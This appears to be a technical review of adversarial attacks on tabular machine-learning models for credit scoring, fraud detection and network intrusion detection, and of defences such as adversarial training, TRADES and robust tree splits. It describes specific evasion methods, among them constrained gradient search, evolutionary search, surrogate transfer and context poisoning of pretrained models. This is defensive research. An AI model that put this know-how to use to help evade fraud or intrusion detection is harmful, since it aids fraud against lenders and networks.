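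When the gradient varies from place to place, an attack can take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, as *projected gradient descent* (PGD) does.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original row.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is.
3. Move each feature a small distance α in the direction that increases the loss.
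4. If the row is now outside the budget, move it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check the model's prediction.

For an L∞ budget, one round is

x(new) = Proj[x + α × sign(gradient of the loss)],

where Proj is the return to the budget in step 4. If the budget is 0.2 and a feature has moved by 0.27, the projection sets its change to 0.2. An L2 projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead. A change of (0.6, −0.3) has a length of 0.67, so a budget of 0.5 reduces it to about (0.45, −0.22).

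The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes one full-sized step from the original row. The *basic iterative method* (BIM) takes several smaller steps, with no random start. On a linear model, all of these methods can reach the same worst case because the gradient always points the same way.

Step size matters when the model is nonlinear. He and colleagues found that BIM became less successful against one network as the budget grew, with its success rate on breast-cancer data falling from about 35% to almost zero. Any change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so the drop came from the attack rather than from greater robustness in the model. Shortening the steps and doubling their number from 10 to 20 removed the drop.

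### What TabAttackBench found

He and colleagues compared five attacks on 11 datasets, three of which included categorical features. They attacked logistic regression, a standard neural network and two *transformers*, which are networks that use attention to combine features. They scaled every numerical feature to the range 0 to 1 and gave each categorical value its own column.

FGSM, BIM and PGD work within an L∞ budget. The other two attacks try to keep the L2 distance small. *DeepFool* treats the model as linear near the current row, moves the row to the estimated decision boundary and repeats until the prediction changes. The *Carlini and Wagner attack* (C&W) minimises the distance plus a penalty for failing to change the prediction.

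The L∞ attacks succeeded most consistently. On many of the numerical datasets, single-step FGSM did about as well as the iterative PGD and BIM, as we would expect if the models were close to linear within the budget. Logistic regression was generally the easiest model to attack on those datasets. Attacking the transformers often required larger budgets, particularly on Adult, a census dataset.

The more successful attacks made larger and more unusual changes. The ranges below cover all four models on the Adult dataset. An outlier is a row unusually far from the original data, accounting for how features vary together.

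| Attack | Average L2 distance | Share of altered rows that are outliers |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | 0.64 to 4.42 | About 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.30 to 0.41 | 20% to 46% |
| C&W | 0.00 to 0.13 | 14% to 34% |

He and colleagues conclude that DeepFool struck the best balance between altering the prediction and keeping changes small. C&W made smaller changes but often failed to alter the prediction. On two numerical datasets, it changed none of the features that logistic regression used, so its short distances partly reflect failed attacks.

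The largest distance in the table, 4.42, comes from PGD and looks wrong. He et al. give PGD's budget in these comparisons as 0.3. Adult has 105 columns after encoding, so the L2 distance could be at most 0.3 × √105, or about 3.07. The run must have exceeded its stated budget, so PGD's distances are a poor basis for comparing it with the other attacks.

The results on *sparsity*, the share of features changed, should also be interpreted with caution. FGSM and BIM changed most numerical features but almost no categorical columns when attacking the neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. He et al. interpret this as a preference for numerical features. However, FGSM changes every column whose gradient is not exactly zero, so the gradient probably never reached the categorical columns.

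PGD changed about half of the categorical columns, possibly because of its random start. A column at 0 can only move up, so restricting values to between 0 and 1 would cancel about half of the random movements. Changing "married" from 0 to 0.3 does not produce a real marital status, so the benchmark is more informative about numerical features than about categorical ones.

On purely numerical data, the L∞ attacks typically changed 80% to 100% of the features. DeepFool, an L2 attack, changed only 17% to 24% on Higgs, a physics dataset with 28 features. This fits the dual-norm rule, under which an L∞ attack changes every useful feature, while an L2 attack puts most of the change into the features to which the prediction is most sensitive.

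### Keeping the search inside the rules

An attack that ignores domain constraints can produce absurd rows. Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, without constraints, and it produced values as high as 247,739 in a categorical field that describes the state of a network connection.

Removing impossible rows after the attack leaves very little to measure. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the Lending Club data and had an average of 3.7 valid rows that changed the prediction. They then made the instalment match its formula during the attack and blocked changes to fields outside the borrower's control. With the same budget, the average rose to 2,832.3. The model had not changed, so the first average was low because the search had used its budget on impossible applications.

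The two additions can have opposite effects. On online card payment data, enforcing the rules during the attack increased the number of valid successful attacks, but blocking the fields a fraudster cannot control reduced it. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend treating a row's validity and the attacker's power as separate questions.

*Constrained Adaptive PGD* (CAPGD) builds the rules into PGD by subtracting penalties for broken rules from the loss and recalculating features that must equal a formula, as described in the previous section. Simonetto and colleagues also changed how the search moves.

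CAPGD's predecessor, CPGD, starts with steps of a tenth of the budget and makes them ten times smaller at fixed points. CAPGD starts with steps of twice the budget and adjusts them according to progress. At each checkpoint, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the objective, or if the best result has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved there.

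CAPGD also uses *momentum*, so each move combines the new direction (weighted 75%) with the previous move (25%). This helps the search keep going when the gradient changes direction. The attack runs once from the original row and again from a random point within the budget, in case the first search gets stuck among invalid rows.

On the credit data, CPGD left the recall of RLN, one of the neural networks, unchanged at 68.3%, while CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%. Across all the tests, CAPGD succeeded on every row where CPGD or LowProFool did, and on another 6,597 where both failed. But, like CPGD, it failed completely on the botnet data.

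### Searching without gradients

The *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack* (MOEVA) needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on tree ensembles. It keeps a population of altered versions of a row and scores each version on three objectives:

- the probability that the model gives to the correct class
- the distance from the original row
- the total penalty for broken rules.

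The attack tries to minimize all three objectives. In each generation, it keeps promising versions and creates new ones by combining their features and making random changes. It does not have to add the objectives together, so a version that fools the model but breaks a rule can survive for a while. Later generations may keep the useful changes and fix the violation.

MOEVA is slower than CAPGD but finds examples that gradient-based search misses. On the botnet data, it reduced TabNet's recall from 96.1% to 0.0% and VIME's from 95.1% to 40.8%. RLN's recall fell only from 97.8% to 94.0% in the standard test. After 1,000 iterations, ten times the usual number, recall was zero for both RLN and VIME. Two other neural networks, STG and TabTransformer, still lost no recall.

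The *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed. The combination is useful because each method succeeds on some rows where the other fails. In a comparison that also included a third attack, best-first search, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows and only MOEVA succeeded on 953.

CAA also saves time when many rows are easy to attack. Against RLN on the credit data, it took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, it was slightly slower than MOEVA because the CAPGD stage produced no successful attacks.

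CAA matched or beat the other attacks in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was STG on the credit data, where best-first search reduced recall to 53.0% and CAA reduced it to 53.6%.

### How fragile undefended models are

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used CAA to compare nine undefended models. These were five neural networks trained on each dataset, two tree ensembles, and the pretrained models TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which received up to 10,000 labelled rows as context.

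The attacker had full access to each model and could alter the row being classified, but not the context. The attack used a budget of 0.5, 10 iterations of CAPGD and 100 of MOEVA. It relied on MOEVA for the tree ensembles because these models have no usable gradient. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with five random seeds and averaged the results.

The attacks covered only rows from the critical class: unpaid loans, phishing links and intensive-care patients who died. Each cell below therefore gives the recall on that class before and after CAA, in percent, not accuracy on the whole dataset.

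| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
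| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

On the credit data, the attack made XGBoost miss about 85% of the defaulters it had caught before. TabPFNv2 missed the same share of those it had caught, although its recall was lower to begin with. STG missed only about 20%.

STG was the most robust model on all three datasets but had the lowest MCC on unaltered data for each. The gap was small for credit, where every model scored between 0.24 and 0.26, but larger for phishing, where STG scored 0.84 and XGBoost 0.94. STG uses adjustable gates to switch features on or off during training, so it may depend less on features that the attacker can change. Djilani and colleagues did not test whether this explains its robustness.

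Recall depends on a model's cut-off. Before the attack on the credit data, TabTransformer's recall was more than ten points higher than TabPFNv2's, but their AUCs were almost equal (0.715 and 0.712). They ranked borrowers about equally well, but TabTransformer flagged more of them. A model that flags more rows can keep a higher recall under attack simply because the critical rows start further from the cut-off.

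The choice of attack also affects which model appears more robust. Under CAPGD alone, TabICL kept a recall of 82.9% on phishing links, compared with 71.5% for STG. Adding MOEVA reversed the order, reducing recall to 20.2% for TabICL and 56.9% for STG. Increasing MOEVA's iterations from 50 to 200 cut the recall of both pretrained models on phishing links by more than half.

TabPFN is weak under attack even though it copes well with some ordinary flaws in data. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that its performance remained high on artificial datasets with irrelevant features, correlated features and wrong labels. An attack differs from these flaws because it searches for the change that would most harm the prediction for a particular row.

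### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker often has no access to the model a bank uses, but can build a substitute model, called a *surrogate*, attack that, and submit the resulting rows to the bank's model. Djilani and colleagues tested this by applying the adversarial examples made for each model to all the others. The table shows the remaining recall on the credit data, in percent.

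| Model used to make the examples | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 27.5 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| VIME | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| RLN | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| TabTransformer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| STG | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

Examples made to attack VIME damaged XGBoost and the pretrained models about as much as direct attacks did. They damaged the random forest much more, reducing its recall to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under direct attack. The forest's apparent advantage over XGBoost therefore came from a weak direct attack. The direct attack was probably weaker because MOEVA had to search the forest without a gradient, while CAPGD could follow VIME's.

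Transfer worked poorly when the surrogate was STG because few attacks on STG had succeeded. STG was also a difficult target, as none of the examples made for other models reduced its recall on the credit data below 59.8%.

Pretrained models are convenient surrogates because an attacker only has to supply labelled rows and doesn't need to train a new network. In the intensive-care data, adversarial examples made for TabICL, a pretrained model, reduced the random forest's recall from 49.3% to 27.7%. Examples made for XGBoost reduced it to 33.6%, and those made for TabNet reduced it the most, to 11.9%.

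Knowing which rows the target uses as context can help an attacker a great deal. On the credit data, an attacker with the exact context reduced TabPFNv2's recall to 9.2%. With a different sample of 10,000 rows from the same source, recall was 32.6%, and with only a tenth of the real context it was 46.0%. For intensive care, the three figures were much closer, at 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%. Keeping the context secret may therefore offer some protection, but not reliably.

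Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether attacks transfer to more recent software. They trained a small neural network to imitate the predicted probabilities of TabPFN-2.5, TabICL or XGBoost, ran 50 steps of PGD on that network, and gave the altered rows to the original model. They used two network intrusion datasets. As a control, they added random noise within the same L∞ limit.

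In most settings, the chosen changes caused more errors than the noise did. This is evidence that the attacks exploited particular directions, rather than the models simply being sensitive to any disturbance. However, Nassiri and colleagues allowed every feature to change and did not check whether real network traffic could produce the altered rows.

They also showed how much damage an attacker can do by changing the context as well as the row. They took 10 of 2,000 context rows, set a few features to 10 standard deviations and labelled the rows as harmless. When they set the same features to the same values in hostile traffic, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of it as harmless and TabICL classified 99.7%. A check for outliers would easily detect these values, but accuracy on ordinary traffic barely changed, so a test on unaltered rows alone would probably miss the attack.

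## Adversarial training of neural networks on tables

Adversarial training uses the attacks from the previous section to train the model. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 18 studies that used this defence or a variation of it, more than used any other.

Standard training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the original rows. Adversarial training replaces each row with its worst allowed version:

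minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over x′ in A(x) of loss(fθ(x′), y) ].

Here x is a row, y is its correct label, fθ is the model, and A(x) contains every version of x that the budget and the domain constraints allow. The attacker solves the maximisation and the defender solves the minimisation.

For a linear model, the maximum has an exact formula. The applicant in the earlier logistic example had a logit of 0.4, which an L∞ budget of 0.2 could lower to −0.08. If this applicant defaults, the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class) is 0.51 on the original row and 0.73 on the altered one. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the altered row instead of the loss on the original row, which standard training uses.

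The attack lowers the logit by 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking the weights of features an applicant can change. The model then becomes less sensitive to changes in those features, but it also uses less of the information in them. Kireev and colleagues say this is why clean accuracy falls.

### The training loop

A neural network has no such formula, so training alternates between an approximate search and a weight update.

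1. Draw a batch of rows and choose which ones to attack.
2. For each chosen row, search for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss.
3. Repair any altered row that breaks a domain constraint.
4. Mix the altered rows, with their original labels, with unaltered rows.
5. Update the weights to reduce the average loss on the mixture.
6. Return to step 1. From time to time, attack a separate validation set to see whether robustness is still improving.

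The search for altered rows has to use the model's current weights, because changes that caused errors earlier in training may no longer do so. Preparing one set of altered rows before training takes less compute, but the model can learn to handle those rows and remain vulnerable to other changes.

Keeping the original label makes sense when a fraudster buys a new email address, since the payment is still fraudulent, but less sense when a change, such as the loss of a job, affects the real risk.

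### Choosing which rows to attack

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, attacks only the critical class, in this case fraudulent payments. This saves computation and matches attackers' incentives, since they have no reason to disguise an honest payment as fraud. But if only fraudulent rows change during training, the model can use signs of alteration to predict the label.

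Training also has to account for rare classes. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a batch of 500 contains about five frauds, so the other 495 rows dominate the average loss. Niewzwaag and colleagues keep all the data and give errors on defaulters more weight. Another option is to discard rows from the common class until both classes are the same size, which is simple but loses information and makes the model overestimate how common fraud is.

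### Choosing the attack

Each step of PGD requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Kireev and colleagues use 20 steps, so training takes roughly 21 times as much computation as standard training. Single-step FGSM only doubles the computation and may be enough if the model is close to linear within the perturbation budget.

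Searches that handle categories exactly are much slower. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports that a graph search takes 1 to 10 seconds per row. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 rows would take between 28 hours and 12 days, and training usually needs many passes.

*DeepTrust* (2025), a method for detecting Android malware, uses a form of adversarial training that Shafahi and colleagues devised for images. It reduces computation by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights. The tabular version makes discrete changes because every feature is either 0 or 1.

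### Repairing the altered rows

The training loop can make some repairs with little computation, such as recalculating a loan instalment from its formula or rounding a count to a whole number. If an attack raises a count from 3 to 4.6, rounding back towards the original gives 4, which is still within any limit that 4.6 was within.

In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) trained three networks on rows altered without regard to the domain constraints, then tested them with CAA, an attack that satisfies those constraints. On the credit data, this training raised recall under attack from 0.1% to 66.1% for the RLN network, but only from 6.6% to 14.7% for VIME.

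On the botnet data, the same training raised VIME's recall under attack from 40.8% to 94.0%. Ignoring the constraints during training probably helped here. Gradient attacks that respect the constraints fail on these data, so training with those attacks would have produced no rows that fooled the model.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that invalid rows are sufficient for training, but they did not train a matching set of networks on valid rows. Their results show that invalid rows can help, but not whether valid rows would help more.

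### Choosing the mixture and the budget

The share of altered rows varies widely between studies.

| Study | Rows altered during training |
|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues | All rows |
| Simonetto and colleagues, *Tabular Bench* | Half of each batch |
| Niewzwaag and colleagues | 20% of the training data |
| Melo and colleagues | 5% of the fraudulent rows |

Altering every training row follows the min-max objective exactly, but keeping some rows clean helps preserve clean accuracy. Melo and colleagues compared several shares of altered rows. Larger shares improved robustness faster in the early rounds, but all shares led to similar robustness in the end, and larger ones did more harm to performance on unaltered data.

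A defender would naturally train with the budget they expect the attacker to have. A smaller budget reduces clean accuracy less and can still help against larger attacks. Simonetto and colleagues trained with a budget of 4/255, a common value for images, and tested with an L2 budget of 0.5. If 4/255 was the limit for each feature, the 63 phishing features could change by at most about 0.12 in L2 distance, a quarter of the test budget. RLN's recall on phishing links under attack still rose from 12.3% to 56.2%.

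### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

The min-max objective uses one loss to penalise both wrong predictions and unstable ones. TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separates them. Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of rows that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly until an allowed change reverses the prediction. If clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 50%, the robust error of 50% consists of 20% natural error and 30% boundary error.

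The training objective also has two parts. In a form equivalent to that in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, TRADES minimises the average of

loss(fθ(x), y) + β × maximum over x′ of KL(fθ(x) ‖ fθ(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean row. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The attacker looks for the change to the row that increases this divergence most, and β sets the weight of the divergence in the loss.

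For our applicant, the attack lowers the predicted probability of default from 0.60 to 0.48, and the divergence is 0.028. The clean loss is 0.51, so the total is 0.54 with β = 1 and 0.68 with β = 6. If the applicant repaid instead, the clean loss would be 0.91 but the penalty would be the same, because it doesn't depend on the correct label.

With β = 0, TRADES is standard training. Raising β makes predictions more stable but puts less emphasis on accuracy. The penalty that β weights is zero for a model that gives every applicant the same probability, so a very large β could produce a stable but useless model.

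Dyrmishi and colleagues' review includes a study that applied TRADES to tabular datasets to get a better balance between robustness and accuracy. But the best-documented tabular experiments, including those of Kireev and colleagues and the TabularBench comparisons, use the ordinary min-max objective. The usual TRADES weight of β = 6 comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. There is no reason to expect the same value to suit loan applications, so a lender would have to try several.

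TRADES can also make a model look more robust than it is. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some image models had much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The gap was more common with small batches, low values of β, high learning rates and many classes. Most tabular tasks have only two classes, which may reduce the risk, but testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients is still a sensible precaution.

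### Training against attackers with limited money

Kireev and colleagues adapted adversarial training to attackers limited by the cost of their changes rather than by a norm. The allowed set A(x) contains every possible row that costs at most ε to produce from x. PGD is difficult to apply here because it moves in small steps, and a feature such as card type can only switch between discrete values.

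They solve this by letting the training attacker make partial changes, so that a category's column can take fractional values. The relaxed cost of changing a categorical feature is

price of the cheapest alternative × ½ × sum of the absolute changes to its columns.

A complete switch from one category to another changes two columns by 1 each, so it costs the full price of the cheapest alternative. Suppose a new card type costs $20 and the budget is $10. A real fraudster could not afford the switch, but the training attacker could move halfway, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

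This relaxation turns the budget into a limit on the weighted sum of the absolute changes, and fast algorithms can project a row back inside that limit. The attacker simulated in training can still make every change that a real attacker could make within the budget. However, the network also learns to resist changes that nobody could make, which may reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

Kireev and colleagues used three datasets: about 3,400 Twitter accounts, 600,000 card transactions and 300,000 home-loan applications. For each dataset, they trained an undefended model and a second model with every feature the attacker could change set to zero. An attacker cannot influence the second model, so a defended model is only worthwhile if it is more accurate than the second one.

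| Dataset | Undefended accuracy | Accuracy without changeable features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bot detection, removing the features lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so Kireev and colleagues didn't train a defence. Any team considering adversarial training could first compare accuracy with and without such features.

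On the other two datasets, they trained TabNet against several assumed attacker budgets. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on almost all the card transactions and earned the attacker an average of about $125 each. After training, attackers with a fixed budget could profit only by spending more than the defender had assumed. A defender who prepared for $10 of spending could still lose heavily to an attacker who spent $1,000.

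Training against an attacker with too large a budget was also a mistake. On the card data, training with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the three changeable features would have been better. A $30 budget covers a new card, an email address and a device, so the attacker can change all three features.

The later paper by Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues improves the relaxation in two ways. First, it requires the columns for each feature to add up to 1. This rules out a move that the earlier rule allowed, in which the training attacker could spend $10 to go from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which describes two card types at once. Second, it gives each switch its own price. A Yahoo address costs $0.12 and an EarthLink one costs $50, whereas the earlier method treated all email addresses as equally cheap.

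They tested this version with TabNet on card fraud, bank-account fraud and simulated card transactions. It had higher clean and robust accuracy than the original method in every comparison, and the gain in clean accuracy was larger. If training accounts for the fact that fraudsters are unlikely to buy an expensive email address, the network can keep using one as evidence of honesty. The result also suggests that the validity of training rows matters, although the new prices may explain some of the improvement.

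### Training against attackers who want a profit

Kireev and colleagues also trained against profit-seeking attackers. Each row's budget is then the attacker's gain minus τ, the smallest profit the defender wants to prevent. With τ = $10, the training attacker can spend $5 on a $15 payment and $1,990 on a $2,000 payment. It leaves payments below $10 unaltered.

On the card data, attackers could succeed against the resulting models only if they accepted a profit smaller than τ. On the home-loan data, the protection was incomplete at the lower values of τ. But even with τ at $1 million, which concentrates the training on the largest loans, the attack success rate fell by 40% with no effect on accuracy.

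Training with a single budget gave much weaker protection to valuable rows. It helped against profit-seeking attackers on the card data, but on the home-loan data it was little better than no defence. One model, trained with a budget of $4,000, increased the attacker's profit.

The price list may explain this. A $4,000 budget covers a false job or housing type, but not the $10,000 needed to move a credit score halfway to its maximum. Training may therefore have made the model rely less on features that are cheap to change and more on the credit score. That would help against someone seeking a small loan, but someone seeking $500,000 can easily afford to change the score. Kireev and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

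Training for profit-seeking attackers also improved robustness against attackers with fixed budgets. Neither method was consistently better against fixed-budget attackers, but profit-based training was consistently better against profit-seeking ones. Kireev and colleagues therefore prefer it when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

The method assumes that changing a row does not change the gain. When fraudsters could also alter the payment amount, the adversarially trained models were still more robust than undefended ones, but a stricter setting of τ no longer reliably gave more protection.

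### Carrying changes through feature engineering

Fraud models usually combine raw details of a payment with aggregates, such as the number of payments made with the same card in the past 24 hours. A fraudster controls the payment but can't edit the aggregate directly. If a training attack raises the count from 5 to 12, that implies seven more payments, whose rows the attack would also have to change.

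Melo and colleagues avoid this by attacking the raw transaction and then updating the features that depend on it. They protect LightGBM, a tree ensemble, rather than a neural network. Training adds decision trees instead of adjusting weights, but the loop of attacking, retraining and attacking again is the same.

They interviewed fraud experts to help set the costs, which add up to 100 for the most extensive attack.

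| Change to the transaction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| New card identifier, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Some updates are exact. If a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment, and that payment falls from $100 to $50, the new total is $1,150. Switching to a new card resets the payment count to 1. Ratios and other features that depend on these values can then be recalculated.

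Changing the time of a payment is harder, because different transactions may then fall within the past 24 hours. Recalculating every aggregate inside the training loop would be slow, so Melo and colleagues use two approximations. For large groups, such as all payments to a busy retailer in a month, they look up the average value at the new time, since one payment barely affects the total. For small groups, such as payments with one card, they train regression models to predict the new aggregate from the original row and the length of the delay.

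Some of these predictions were poor, so Melo and colleagues removed the aggregates they could not estimate well, after checking that this did not significantly reduce the fraud model's performance. A company whose best features were hard to estimate would have to choose between accepting poor estimates and losing performance.

The data came from a payment network and contained about 34 million online card transactions, of which 1.2% were fraudulent, with about 250 engineered features. The first ten weeks were for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing.

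The attack tries possible values for every feature, keeps the change that lowers the fraud score most, and repeats. After each round of attacks, the model trains on the altered frauds until its validation performance stops improving.

Melo and colleagues measured performance with *partial AUC*, the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1%, where the model wrongly flags one in 100 legitimate payments. The original model scored 0.42 out of a possible 1 and caught 58% of the fraud at the 1% limit.

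On unaltered test data, the adversarially trained models scored 4% to 7% lower than the original model. If these are relative losses, as the paper's other figures suggest, the score fell from 0.42 to about 0.39 or 0.40. Training against the most aggressive attacks caused the largest loss, but it prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under very aggressive attacks, the original model did no better than random guessing.

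Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often fraudsters attack. If a moderate attack lowers an undefended model's score by 30%, and hardening lowers the score by 5% with or without an attack, hardening gives a higher average score when attacks occur more than about one-sixth of the time. Real losses also depend on the size of the payments.

On the validation data, the loss was only about 1% for the configuration that Melo and colleagues chose. The test period came later, so fraud patterns may have changed, and a few weeks of validation data may understate the loss.

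### Learning to recognise the attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues did the most detailed recent comparison of attacks for adversarial training on credit data. They trained logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on mixtures of 80% clean and 20% altered rows. The attacks changed only features that an applicant could plausibly control, such as income and loan purpose. These are the results for the neural network.

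| Altered training rows | AUC, clean | AUC, FGSM | AUC, random corruption | AUC, DeepFool | Recall on defaulters, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.878 | 77.3% |
| FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.852 | 0.891 | 68.4% |
| Random corruption | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 75.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.853 | 0.901 | 78.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.867 | 0.898 | 71.9% |

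Training on rows perturbed with FGSM protected the network very well against FGSM but not against random corruption. Training on the mixture protected it more evenly. Clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.8% after FGSM training, but only because the network predicted fewer defaults, and it identified fewer of the real defaulters.

The AUC of 0.952 is suspicious because it is higher than the AUC on clean data, and an attack should make rows harder to classify. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM moves features by a fixed amount, and the trained model learns to recognise this shift.

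After FGSM training, the logistic regression model caught 71.0% of defaulters on clean data and 86.8% on attacked data. Its results for borrowers who repaid were identical in both tests, which suggests that the attack altered only defaulters' records and that the model had learned to treat the alteration as a sign of default.

A gradient attack on that logistic regression could only have made defaulters look safer. The altered test rows must therefore have come from an attack on a different model, most likely the one without a defence. The high scores show that the trained model could detect an attack designed for its predecessor, but not how it would perform against an applicant who adapts to the new model.

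A similar approach won a competition at the ECML-PKDD machine-learning conference in 2025. The winning entry, *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025), trained a neural network on a large number of rows from an approximate copy of the organisers' attack generator. The paper argues that training rows need to match the test attack closely. This works well when the organisers describe their attack, but a bank trying to detect fraud has no such description.

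### Other ways training can fail

An attack may be too weak for the model to learn anything from it. The main sign is that, from the start of training, the loss on altered rows is barely higher than the loss on the originals. A simple check is to run the training attack on an undefended model first. If it rarely succeeds there, because of a poor step size or constraints that block the search, adversarial training amounts to standard training with more computation.

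Invalid rows cause a different problem. If every altered loan has an instalment that doesn't match its amount, the network can learn to detect the mismatch instead of becoming less sensitive to the amount. It would then do well against attacks that break the formula linking the two, but badly against attacks that satisfy it. Testing the network against both kinds of attack would reveal this.

Adversarial training can also produce a model that predicts the same class for every row. In TabularBench, an adversarially trained TabNet reached 79.9% accuracy on the credit data but identified no defaulters and had an MCC of 0.

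Collapse can be the correct solution to a badly chosen objective. When 20% of borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a 20% probability has an average loss of 0.50, and no attack can increase it. If every more informative model has a loss above 0.50 under attack, the constant model solves the min-max problem. Giving defaulters more weight discourages the model from predicting repayment for everyone, but it can't restore information that the training attacker can erase. In that case, the defender needs a smaller attack budget in training or features that are harder to change.

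## Making tree ensembles less sensitive

Adversarial training of a neural network relies on gradients, which a tree ensemble lacks because its output is constant between thresholds. If a tree splits applicants at an income of $40,000, a $2 change can move someone who earns $40,001 across the split, while a $10,000 change won't move someone who earns $60,000.

As with the CatBoost model described earlier, an attack that estimates slopes can make XGBoost look safer than it is. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested XGBoost on phishing data with ZOO, which estimates slopes, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that increase the error. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy was 0.98 under ZOO, about the same as with no attack, and 0.36 under Square Attack. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 did not make it more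 effective.

The main methods for hardening trees therefore change how a tree chooses its thresholds.

### One split by hand

The usual algorithm for building a decision tree tries many thresholds on every feature and keeps the one that best separates the classes. A common measure of separation is *Gini impurity*, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is one class's share of a group. It is 0 when the group contains a single class and 0.5 when the classes are evenly mixed. A split's score is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by size, and lower is better.

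Suppose ten borrowers have these debt-to-income ratios, in percent.

| Outcome | Ratios |
|---|---|
| Repaid | 5, 7, 9, 11, 19 |
| Defaulted | 20, 21, 22, 30, 32 |

An ordinary tree splits at 19.5, which separates the classes perfectly. Now suppose each ratio can move by up to 2 points, in whichever direction does more harm. The borrowers at 19, 20 and 21 can cross the threshold. If all three do, the lower group contains four repayers and two defaulters, and the upper group contains one repayer and three defaulters. The impurity rises from 0 to

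0.6 × 2 × (4/6)(2/6) + 0.4 × 2 × (1/4)(3/4) = 0.42.

The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds. Errors are borrowers on the wrong side.

| Threshold | Impurity | Errors | Borrowers who can cross | Worst-case impurity | Worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 19.5 | 0.00 | 0 | 3 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 20.5 | 0.17 | 1 | 4 | 0.48 | 4 |
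| 21.5 | 0.29 | 2 | 3 | 0.38 | 3 |
| 26 | 0.38 | 3 | 0 | 0.38 | 3 |

The threshold with the lowest worst-case impurity is 15. It wrongly flags the borrower at 19, so clean accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, but accuracy under attack rises from 70% to 90%. The loss in clean accuracy depends on how far ratios can move. If they could move by less than half a point, no borrower could cross the ordinary threshold of 19.5, and it would be best with or without an attack.

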